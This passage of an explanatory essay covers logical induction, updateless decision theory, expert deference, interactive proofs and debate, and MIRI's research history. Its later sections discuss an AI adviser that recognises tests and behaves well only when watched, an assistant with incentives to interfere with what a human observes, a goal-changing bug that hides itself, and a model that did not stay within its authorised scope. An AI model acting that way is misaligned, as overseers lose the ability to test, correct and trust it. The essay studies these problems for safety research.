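All these results concern the long run. They imply nothing about the 87,653rd digit, because a logical inductor may lose a limited amount of money to any trader. It could price that digit badly for a million days, or distrust its later self for just as long, and still satisfy the criterion.

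There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could take any statement and give the days from which its price must stay above 90 cents, 99 cents, and so on if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. Searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time would then reveal whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do for a system like PA. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

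The theorems are also about beliefs, not actions. The algorithm doesn't decide what to do or even what to think about next, so a logical inductor can't direct its computation to the one digit that matters for a decision. To make decisions, an agent also has to consider what would happen if it took actions that it won't in fact take. If the agent's program is going to choose a, then "the agent chooses b" is a false mathematical statement about that program. A share in "the agent chooses b and gets 10" will pay nothing whether or not b would have been worth 10, so traders have no incentive to predict b's consequences correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such impossible cases.

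### From beliefs to a decision

Researchers have nevertheless tried to build a decision-maker on logical induction. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for such an agent and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. A result of this kind can involve a choice between two plans on day t. The agent can keep choosing its own actions, or it can let another program X choose them until day f(t) and then take over again. The agent's decision procedure would tile, at least against this sort of modification, if the agent never expected to gain by handing over to X.

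This is hard to show in a useful form for two reasons. First, the traders can keep the agent's estimate of X's actions accurate only if they can find the sentence to bet on, which has to specify what X will do. In the case that matters for Vingean reflection, X's actions take too long to compute, so no efficient trader can write that sentence down.

The second difficulty is that the comparison can become trivial. If day n contributes at most 1/2ⁿ to the agent's total utility, all the days after day 20 together contribute less than a millionth. Any two plans for those days then have almost equal value, so a theorem that holds only up to errors tending to zero can't be used to distinguish an excellent program from a disastrous one. To get a meaningful result, one has to rescale the utilities as time passes so that future choices still matter.

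### A poor prior

If an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) reasons by logical induction, its prior consists of what it believed in its first few days. Demski and colleagues call such a prior terrible because it can contain almost any beliefs.

Suppose that on day one the agent gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 99%, and expects this to hold whatever its later calculations show. It can later take a bet that wins $10 if the digit is a 7 and loses $20 if it isn't. By its day-one beliefs, accepting has an expected value of 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $20 = $9.70. So the UDT agent accepts even if it has calculated by then that the digit is a 3, whereas an agent that trusted its later calculations would decline. The self-trust theorem doesn't prevent this mistake, because it guarantees trust only in the long run and a UDT agent keeps judging its actions by its earliest beliefs.

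The obvious remedy, letting the agent update on its calculations, has a drawback. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that always updates refuses to give Omega $10 after heads, and so forfeits the $100 on tails. Demski and colleagues use a variation of that problem to illustrate the behavior they want instead. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely at the start, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts.

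In Version A, if the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after heads and the same practice tosses. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate h, the probability of heads. Being willing to pay is worth

> (1 − h) · $100 − h · $10,

which is positive as long as h is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight practice tosses, the best estimate of h is 9/10, so being willing to pay is worth $1. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12. Being willing to pay would then cost about 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse.

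In Version B, Omega adds up the probabilities of all the practice results after which the agent would pay, and gives it the $100 with that total probability if the coin lands tails. Now the agent should pay even after ten heads in a row. Let r be the probability of seeing ten heads in practice. If the agent's policy is to pay in that case, its chance of getting the $100 after tails rises by r. Averaged over all possible biases, the coin lands tails half the time, so this increase is worth $50 × r, while the payments cost at most $10 × r.

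The same agent therefore takes account of the practice tosses in Version A and disregards them in Version B. One can see why by dividing its expected utility among the observations o that it might make:

> E(u | a) = Σₒ p(o | a) · E(u | a, o)

Here *a* stands for "I respond to ten heads in this way". In Version A, this response doesn't affect the agent's prospects after any other practice result, so only the term for ten heads matters. Maximising that term is the same as updating on the ten heads. In Version B, the response also affects what Omega pays after other results, so the agent has a reason not to update.

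Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way. By default it would rely on the digit it has calculated, and set it aside only if it saw a definite advantage in doing so. They don't yet know which conditions on an agent's early beliefs would produce this behaviour.

### Turning thoughts into observations

This is difficult partly because thinking has no obvious counterpart to a practice toss. A reasoner that thinks for another day changes many of its probabilities a little, rather than receiving one new fact. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list.

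On any given day, a logical inductor has meaningful prices for only finitely many statements. A statement that specified all of tomorrow's prices would be far longer than any of these, so the agent has no sensible probability for what it will "observe". Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, supplies these probabilities. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor whose prices obey the basic laws of probability. It keeps the prices of the short statements, apart from some rounding, and sets new prices for the very long ones, where no efficient trader can exploit the change.

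Let Q stand for a complete list of prices that the inductor might have tomorrow, and Q(φ) for the price of φ on that list. The new prices have to satisfy two conditions:

> P(φ | tomorrow's list is Q) = Q(φ)
>
> P(φ) = Σ_Q P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ)

Under the first condition, an agent that learned tomorrow's prices would adopt them today. Under the second, today's price is exactly the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For the digit, suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's price for a 7 will still be 10 cents, an 18% chance that it will be 0 and a 2% chance that it will be $1. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.1, which is today's price. With both conditions, each day of thinking counts as a Bayesian update on one very long observation, as a UDT agent needs it to.

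The conditions still allow strange beliefs. The agent could satisfy both while being certain that tomorrow's prices will be exactly the same as today's. It would then have given zero probability to every real change of mind. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the construction as incomplete and suggest further conditions. For example, an agent that believes a general statement should also believe each instance of it, including instances too long for it to have priced. Its expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations for each.

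They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make it possible to adapt UDT 1.0 to agents with limited computing, but they have not proved it. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto used additional conditions of this kind to define an updateless agent based on logical induction. Demski and colleagues concede that the resulting version of UDT wasn't very good, and the work didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

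In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski reports that he continued the project through 2025 with four trainees. More recently, he has proposed studying trust between agents that update, instead of updateless ones. He describes this plan in *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Agents that update act on their current beliefs, so they don't have to rely on a poor prior. He plans to use two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing the progress of AI. The self-trust theorem only covers an inductor's trust in its own later prices, so it doesn't apply between the two.

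## When should a weaker agent defer to a stronger one?

A logical inductor can learn to trust its own later beliefs, but a different agent may have learned in other ways, want other things and describe the world in other terms. Epistemologists have asked when one should defer to such an agent, which means adopting its beliefs or choices because one expects them to be better than one's own.

### Adopting an expert's beliefs

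In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle for a person's own future beliefs, and other philosophers have since applied it to experts. Write π for the trustor's probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For every statement A and every set of probabilities ρ that the expert might have, the principle requires

> π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A).

A trustor that learned that the expert gives rain a 70% chance would then do the same.

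The principle has well-known exceptions. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, mentions people who expect to be forgetful, tired, prejudiced or under the influence of drugs. Someone may expect to forget today's lunch within a year, but that is no reason to doubt the memory now. Van Fraassen replied in 1995 that in such cases the person's epistemic self ceases to exist. Spohn finds this strange. He prefers to restrict the principle and add a reverse version, under which people who have forgotten things should adopt their earlier probabilities if they learn what these were. Under both versions, people follow the beliefs they themselves consider superior.

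But a weaker agent needs help making this judgement. In 1986 Haim Gaifman defined an expert as anyone whose probabilities satisfy the principle for the trustor. As Spohn remarks, this makes the advice to trust experts a tautology, so it can't help a trustor find out who the experts are.

Van Fraassen also defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) argue that the bookmaker in such arguments must have the same cognitive limits as the agent, so a weaker agent isn't irrational merely because a stronger one could win bets against it.

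### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection also fails if the expert isn't certain of its own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Suppose one possible set of expert opinions, ρ, includes only 70% confidence that ρ is what the expert believes. A trustor that supposes the expert's opinions are ρ must be 100% confident that they are ρ, but Reflection requires it to be 70% confident. No trustor can therefore satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert might be modest in this way.

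For example, a trustor might think frost is 50% likely, while a forecaster gives it 90% if frost is coming and 20% if not. The trustor knows this, so it would be certain of frost if it learned that the forecaster's probability was 90%. The forecaster would be certain too if it knew its own probability exactly, but it isn't sure how confident it is, just as people often aren't.

A popular repair, New Reflection, has the trustor adopt what the expert would believe if the expert learned its own opinions:

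> π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

This condition is too weak. A forecaster might give frost a 20% chance when frost is coming and an 80% chance when it isn't. The forecaster meets the condition because it could work out the weather correctly if somebody told it its own probability. But without being told, it always bets on the wrong side.

### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good, who foresaw machines that design better machines, proved a theorem in 1967 about an agent that can learn something before it acts. If e is what the agent might learn and a is an action, then

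> E(maxₐ E(u | a, e)) ≥ maxₐ E(u | a).

The right side is the agent's expected utility if it picks its best action now, and the left side is its expected utility if it learns e before choosing. Learning e can't lower expected utility, because whatever e turns out to be, the agent can still take the action it would have chosen without it.

Suppose the trustor can make an even bet of 10 on whether there will be frost. At 50%, betting on either side is worth nothing on average. An adviser who is right 80% of the time offers a free forecast, and following it is worth

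> 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = 6.

The theorem holds if the agent gives up nothing to get the information, updates on it correctly, and keeps the same goals and options after receiving it. The adviser's goals don't matter as long as the agent's probabilities account for them, since the agent can ignore the advice.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a similar view of AI systems that outperform human experts. It proposes a total evidence account, under which people weigh a system's answer alongside their other evidence. But the agent in Good's theorem must be able to work out the best action for every piece of evidence it might receive. A weaker agent may receive a plan that would take it a century to evaluate. If it has to act sooner, it can only ignore the plan or follow it without understanding it.

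### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions. A trustor values an expert if, in every decision problem, it expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option it could pick itself:

> E_π(u(the expert's choice)) ≥ E_π(u(a)), for every option a.

They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The trustor doesn't need to know what the expert will choose, and the expert may be modest. In the frost bet, the forecaster always backs the right side, whether its forecast is 90% or 20%, so its choice is worth 10. The trustor benefits from letting it decide, even though it violates Reflection.

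To find out when an expert meets this standard, Dorst and colleagues introduce total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as tonight's temperature or the payoff of a bet, and let E_P(X) be the expert's estimate of it. A trustor totally trusts the expert if

> E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every X and every number t.

If the trustor learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, its own estimate must also be at least t. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has much the same form, but concerns the reasoner's own later beliefs.

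Dorst and colleagues prove that a trustor values an expert if and only if it totally trusts the expert. For one half of the proof, they turn a failure of total trust into a decision that the trustor would rather make itself. Suppose that whenever the expert estimates X at 5 or more, the trustor expects X to be only 3, and that the expert's estimate never falls between 4.9 and 5. Given a choice between X and a sure payment of 4.9, the expert takes X if its estimate is at least 5 and takes the payment otherwise. The trustor expects to do better by always taking the payment itself, because it expects only 3 in the cases where the expert would take X.

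It isn't enough for the trustor to follow the expert's probabilities of particular statements, even if it also follows the expert's conditional probabilities. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible situations, to which the trustor gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. Every set of opinions that the expert might have favours accepting it, but the trustor expects a loss:

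> 0.17 · 29 − 0.56 · 3 − 0.27 · 13 = −0.26.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues prove this for measures that score one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

These equivalences don't determine what the trustor believes about the expert. The frost forecaster deserves trust because the trustor already knows how the forecaster's probabilities vary with the weather. The definition also assumes shared goals, since the expert chooses the option it expects to have the highest utility for the trustor.

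### An adviser with other goals

Now suppose the trustor can't use the frost adviser's forecast itself and has to hand over control. With probability q, the adviser has other goals and will use that control to cause a loss of 1,000. Otherwise it places the bet and is right 80% of the time, as before. Deferring is worth

> (1 − q) · 6 − q · 1,000,

which is positive only if q is below 6/1,006, or about 0.6%. A trustor that is 99% sure of the adviser's goals should therefore refuse. If the adviser were always right about frost, the 6 would become 10 and the limit would rise only to about 1%. Competence alone does not justify trust.

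Limiting what the adviser can do helps much more. If it can only choose a side of the bet, the worst it can do is lose 10. Deferring then pays as long as

> (1 − q) · 6 − q · 10 > 0,

so q can be as high as 37.5%.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this trade-off. The theory considers how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the trustor's, and its "reach", meaning the options it has and the situations it gets into.

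In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared Alice's goals, he would leave the box closed only after ruling out the 8, and letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than it is worth to Alice, with equal probability. Counting all twelve cases, his choices bring her 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues' own score shows a wider gap because their sum leaves out two of Bob's correct choices, but they reach the same conclusion.)

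Delegating every decision requires near-perfect agreement between trustor and trustee, which is a much stricter condition. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the trustee is certain of its own beliefs and values and that a sufficiently rich range of choices is available. Under these assumptions, for any two actions a and b, if the trustor would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the trustee believes and wants, the trustee must also prefer a to b.

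Trusting an agent with only a few decisions requires much less. Suppose the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The trustor thinks rain is 50% likely and considers the trustee extremely underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when it is certain and 40% when it is impossible. Whatever the price, the trustor does at least as well by letting the trustee decide as by relying on its own 50% estimate. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and the trustee's estimate is 60%, the trustee declines a ticket that the trustor would buy if it knew that estimate. The forum post *Local Trust* has a similar case in which the expert is overconfident.

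A stronger agent's greater reach can make up for its different goals. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can reach three boxes, each equally likely to come up. If she opens only those worth opening, they are worth 2, 0 and 0, an average of about 0.67. Bob can also reach two other boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice gains by letting him choose even if he keeps a fee of 1. She would gain even if Bob tried to harm her, provided his worst option were better for her than her own best. In the adviser example, greater reach has the opposite effect because it makes a loss of 1,000 possible.

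### A weak checker and a strong prover

A weak agent can sometimes rely on a stronger one without knowing anything about its goals. Interactive proofs, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, are one example. In these proofs, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has little.

Suppose the claim is about two diagrams, each made of 100 dots with lines joining some of them. The prover says that no rearrangement of the dots turns one diagram into the other. The number of possible rearrangements has 158 digits, so the checker can't try them all. Instead, it does this:

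1. It secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams.
2. It shuffles the dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. It asks the prover which diagram this was.
4. It repeats the first three steps 20 times and accepts the claim only if the prover is right every time.

If the diagrams really differ, a strong enough prover can always tell which one it has been shown. If they don't, the shuffled picture is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. In that case,

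> for every prover, p(the checker accepts the claim) ≤ 1/2²⁰,

which is less than one in a million.

This has the quantified form that the Vingean principle requires, and it covers provers far cleverer than the checker, including hostile ones. The checker could set q to 100%, whereas the trustor in the adviser example had to keep it below 0.6%. The checker can't confirm the claim with a quick multiplication, as was possible with the factoring program, so it relies on questions that the prover can't answer reliably unless the claim is true.

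In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed that an efficient checker can use this method to verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation would take. This includes claims about who can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have used such a proof, because the prover would have to solve the game completely, whereas Deep Blue only had to play better than Kasparov.

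Researchers have tried to obtain similar guarantees from provers with limited computing power. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge. One debater divides its argument into steps, the other picks a step to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to decide directly. But a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the mistake, even knowing there is one.

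Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their prover divides the claim into steps, and an estimator gives each step a probability. The estimator no longer has to locate the mistake, because the prover must pick a step and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues on that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the steps' probabilities do not change the conclusion much. An argument that depends on 100 independent steps is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely.

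All these methods need a claim that is definitely true or false, and debate also needs steps small enough for the judge to assess. The claim that two diagrams match is definitely true or false, but a claim such as "this is a good way to run the hospital for the next ten years" depends on what counts as good, on events that nobody can repeat and on thousands of later decisions. The methods also assume that the prover only sends messages, which the checker handles exactly as the rules prescribe. A successor that controls machinery could do harm before the checker finished asking questions. One could break a long task into claims and check each before acting, but this would slow the successor to the checker's pace, as in Weaver's proposal.

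### One inductor for people, another for AI

Without a reliable check of this kind, a trustor needs reasons to expect the other agent to judge well on matters the trustor can't settle itself. In his MATS profile, Demski asks when one of his two logical inductors, which stand for human progress and AI progress, should trust the other. Total trust assumes that the trustor has a fixed and consistent set of probabilities, but both of Demski's agents would still be working out what follows from their beliefs.

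The betting argument suggests part of an answer. Suppose traders in the human inductor's market could read the AI inductor's prices. One trader might buy a share whenever the AI's price was at least 5 cents above the human price, and sell one whenever it was at least 5 cents below. If the AI's prices were consistently better and the bets were eventually settled, this trader would keep making money until the human prices moved closer to the AI's. The human inductor would then learn to defer without knowing how the AI reached its conclusions.

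However, traders can't profit on questions that nobody ever settles, and these may include many philosophical ones. The human inductor might also take a very long time to learn whom to follow. A single act of deference wouldn't violate the logical induction criterion, however large the loss it caused. Demski has posed the question but hasn't yet published a theorem that answers it.

The argument also covers only beliefs. Demski wrote in *seeking collaborators* that researchers might completely solve the problem of trust under computational uncertainty and still learn little about when people can trust AI systems. He expects that work to apply mainly to trust between AI systems with precisely fixed values.

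### Values that neither side fully knows

People often don't know exactly what they want. In assistance games, a common model of value learning, an AI system tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing at first what they are. Demski points out that the standard version assumes the human knows their own preferences. He wants a model in which the AI system can align with people who are still uncertain about their values, and suspects that such a model would clarify corrigibility.

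Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) sketches how this might work. Demski observes that an agent's parts usually serve common purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water, so good advice to one part shouldn't set it against the others. Demski suggests treating what the agent might care about as an unknown quantity. The agent's decisions share a purpose if they all concern the same unknown quantity, even when they involve different beliefs about it.

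Suppose a nurse and an AI system are caring for a patient who can't speak. The nurse thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient would want to go home, while the AI system thinks it more likely that the patient would want to stay in hospital. Their recommendations differ, but both want to follow the patient's wishes. If they found a letter in which the patient asked to go home, both would recommend that. Treating the patient's wishes as a fact about the world turns their disagreement about goals into one about beliefs, to which total trust can apply. This wouldn't work if the AI system cared only about freeing the bed.

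Demski's idea also bears on when an agent should update. In counterfactual mugging, an agent could reasonably refuse to pay if it cares only about money in the real world and regards the coin's result as part of what determines which world that is. An agent with no uncertainty about its values would follow updateless decision theory and pay. Demski says he hasn't worked out all the details.

If an AI system serves several people, it also has to handle conflicts between their values. Demski cites work by Andrew Critch showing that an agent serving people with different beliefs and values can be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another. Giving one person everything can meet this standard, so Demski wants additional conditions, such as fairness and a guarantee that the outcome isn't catastrophic by anyone's values. He has suggested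 giving the traders in a logical inductor values as well as beliefs.

### Different concepts

The condition for total trust involves a quantity X that both the trustor and the expert estimate. But a more capable agent might not use the concept that defines X. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, so one of them might have wanted to know how much phlogiston a piece of wood contained. A modern chemist knows far more about burning but has no estimate of the phlogiston.

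Somebody would have to translate the question, and the translation might fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a trustor wants its successor to keep people healthy, but the successor reasons about thousands of measurements, none of which exactly measures health. A formula that combines them might match the trustor's judgements about every patient so far and then give absurd results for a treatment nobody had imagined.

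Updateless decision theory also has this difficulty. The agent chooses according to a prior, which gives probabilities to statements in a particular set of concepts. In *Coherent Care*, Demski says that assuming a prior seems to have a significant drawback if the agent's concepts can change, and that such changes seem important for understanding trust between people and AI systems. He considers making the prior part of the agent's current state, alongside its updated beliefs. Earlier, he suggested letting new stocks enter the market used in logical induction, so that the market could acquire new concepts. In *seeking collaborators*, he called his ideas on this subject murky and speculative.

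### A trustee that expects to be tested

Testing seems an obvious way to learn about another agent's goals. Suppose the trustor thinks there is a 5% chance that the frost adviser has other goals, far above the 0.6% it can accept. If an adviser with other goals would misbehave in one test out of ten, then 21 tests without misbehaviour would bring that chance below 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the adviser can't tell tests from real decisions. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one test out of 200, and the trustor needs 434 tests. If it recognises all of them, it passes just as an honest adviser would, and the probability stays at 5% however many tests the trustor runs. A more capable adviser will usually be better at recognising tests, so the evidence from testing gets weaker as the benefits of deferring grow.

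In another version of his MATS profile, Demski gives this as a reason why observations of intelligent agents are hard to generalise. Such agents can break previously reliable patterns, often deliberately.

*Coherent Care* raises a related question about fairness in decision problems. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's beliefs on entering it match what happens when that agent is in it. Under the stricter of his two versions of this condition, when a predictor imagines how the agent would act, the imagined agent has to know that it might be imaginary. Somebody who tests an adviser with an invented situation is in a similar position to the predictor. If the adviser knows that the situation might be a test, it may behave well only because it doesn't want to get caught. Frequent tests could then deter an adviser from causing harm without revealing whether it would like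 to.

A trustee may also influence what the trustor sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2025) shows that when neither a human nor the AI assistant trying to help them can see everything, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes. One such incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or has a separate way to tell the assistant their preferences. An incentive to interfere can also arise if the human follows the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. A weaker trustor is likely to make mistakes, so it can't assume that even a trustee with the right goals will let it see everything.

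## Is this the right problem to work on?

No laboratory could run the agents in these theorems, and the theorems depend on assumptions that real AI systems are unlikely to meet. Yet Demski has called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses how people can be justified in trusting an AI system. Tiling is also relevant to whether a system would keep its safeguards if it could remove them.

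Demski wants theorems because he thinks a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. In his view, even the best arguments that AI is dangerous or that it will be safe are still informal. A theorem's assumptions are explicit even when they are unrealistic, so researchers can try to weaken them one at a time.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explains how MIRI mostly chose its problems. Rather than imagining disasters, its researchers supposed they had a computer the size of Jupiter, tried to design a safe AI system in theory, and looked for what they still couldn't do. They saw the Löbian obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and had no plans to build an AI system out of a theorem prover. In an appendix, Yudkowsky says techniques fit for a real AI system will probably have very simple cores. Where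 MIRI's current solution looks hard, he thinks its researchers are still "flailing around".

### Would a competent agent need a theory?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the consistency waterfall and reflective oracles, doubts that stable self-improvement needs its own solution. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B, so it has to estimate

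> E(u | A builds B).

Christiano treats this as something for A to estimate, like any other consequence of its actions. If A estimates as well as people do, its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, so it will give B's existence the right weight. In the handover, where doing the job alone was worth 6, A would need only a sensible estimate of the chance that its successor would choose well. It could base this estimate on experience, as people do when they decide how much to trust themselves, and wouldn't need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound.

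Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to a human-level AI system.

One argument is that a long series of self-modifications requires extreme confidence in each. Yudkowsky points out that people never make billions of self-modifications in a row, so their success doesn't show that human-quality reasoning would be good enough. Christiano thinks "billions" is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14, times as efficient. By then, he argues, it is so much better at designing AI that it has made the earlier work obsolete, so the earlier work only has to get the system through perhaps tens of changes.

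Even ten changes, each with an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster, would carry a total risk of almost 10%. Christiano expects the risk to be lower because related changes tend to fail together and earlier versions can watch later ones. He worries mainly about a bug that changes a program's goal and gives it a reason to hide this, while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He thinks designers can avoid such a specific fault much more easily than bugs in general.

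Another objection is that an AI system might lack some valid pattern of reasoning and pass the defect on to every successor. Christiano replies that an effective reasoner will adopt any pattern that helps it make correct predictions, including patterns its designers left out.

### How would anyone know that the agent is competent?

Christiano's argument starts with an agent that already has good values and good judgement. In a reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein accepts much of what he concludes from this. Suppose the first agent has a clean design that its makers understand, and makes ten or twenty improvements of 30% each. Every version stays in charge of the next one and watches its reasoning for problems such as mistakes or thoughts of deceiving its predecessor. If it finds one, it shuts the new version down and fixes it. Twenty improvements would make the final version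 about 190 times as efficient as the first. Fallenstein agrees that this version might well be able to work out a way of reasoning reliable enough for much more radical changes.

The difficulty is getting the first agent. People would need good reason to believe that it is pursuing the goals they gave it and will reason well about problems unlike any they have tested it on. Formal proofs could provide this assurance for many tasks, but not for the philosophical work of inventing new standards of reasoning. Fallenstein can't directly test whether the agent reasons well when it checks successors three levels down, and nobody can run many intelligence explosions to measure how often they go well.

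Yudkowsky was at first more confident about the agent's reasoning, though not about its goals. Suppose an agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and leading mathematicians spent a month confirming that the proofs were correct and insightful. He thought an intelligence explosion started by this agent would probably produce a superintelligence with the same goals, good or bad. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test everything the agent will have to do. For example, it may have to revise the concepts that express its goals, or stop treating its own mind as separate from the world. These examples changed Yudkowsky's view significantly.

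A commenter on the post replied that an agent that predicts the world well should also predict the AI systems it builds. The commenter agreed that the main difficulty is making sure the agent has the right goals, but doubted that research on self-modification would help much with this. This is a serious objection to the programme because the 2025 tiling theorems take the agent's utility function as given. But it doesn't justify leaving the problem to an AI system, because people would still need a reason to trust that system.

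### Would AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

*The AI AI safety problem* (2020), a blog post, argues that people need to solve the safety problem only once, for an AI system at about human level, because a safe system won't improve itself until it has worked out how to keep its successors safe.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems would probably avoid improving themselves even if people hadn't made them safe, because they have the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including those they might become. Salib accepts that some AI systems might be able to improve themselves but not to recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and so face no risk.

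If Salib is right, AI systems that can't trust their successors would be held back from improving themselves, including systems with bad goals. A complete theory of trust could remove this restraint. The theory's value for safety would depend on whether it helped people judge AI systems as well as helping AI systems judge their successors.

### The 2016 assessment

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers and results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on describing the logic of a theorem prover inside itself. Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt were technical advisers, and eight academics wrote outside reviews.

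Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people could start such a project immediately. But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on an actual self-updating program. They also didn't appear to have built a proof checker inside the logic, which such a program would need.

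The two advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that it mattered much for safety. One agreed with Christiano and expected no comparable difficulty for agents that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser also thought that people probably couldn't prove strong claims about practical AI systems and would have to test the systems' reliability by experiment. The other adviser found the paper more impressive than any other MIRI work they knew, but expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped. If the obstacle did arise, designers could get around it by giving the first agent enough extra axioms to cover any chosen number of successors.

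Soares agreed that probabilistic reasoners probably wouldn't face the same problem, and said that MIRI was trying to turn this intuition into a theory. But he thought the theory was still necessary even with heuristics, since heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He thought that adding axioms for a fixed number of successors would avoid the immediate problem but leave the gap in the theory.

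He traced the disagreement mainly to two other questions. He thought that making smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research the funder might support. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

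Open Philanthropy still recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year. One reason was that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research. His doubts about stable self-improvement evidently didn't extend to the whole agenda.

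The assessment is weaker evidence about later research on trust, because only one of the five items directly concerned reasoning about similar agents, and that item used the proof-based approach. MIRI (2016) replied that two papers the reviewers had considered unimportant had led directly to logical induction, a result the outside reviewers hadn't seen. The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017).

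### Successors that AI systems help to build

Ten years after the assessment, deep learning systems do much of the work on their own successors. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. A company post in September said that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Developers rely heavily on tests when deciding whether to release a successor. For example, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

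Soares hoped that basic research would lead to a different kind of AI, which has not happened so far. His other concern has become more urgent, because people now have to judge AI systems that earlier ones helped to build, and a capable system may recognise a test. But the pace of development also leaves less time to turn theorems about idealised agents into something engineers can use.

### A part that never changes

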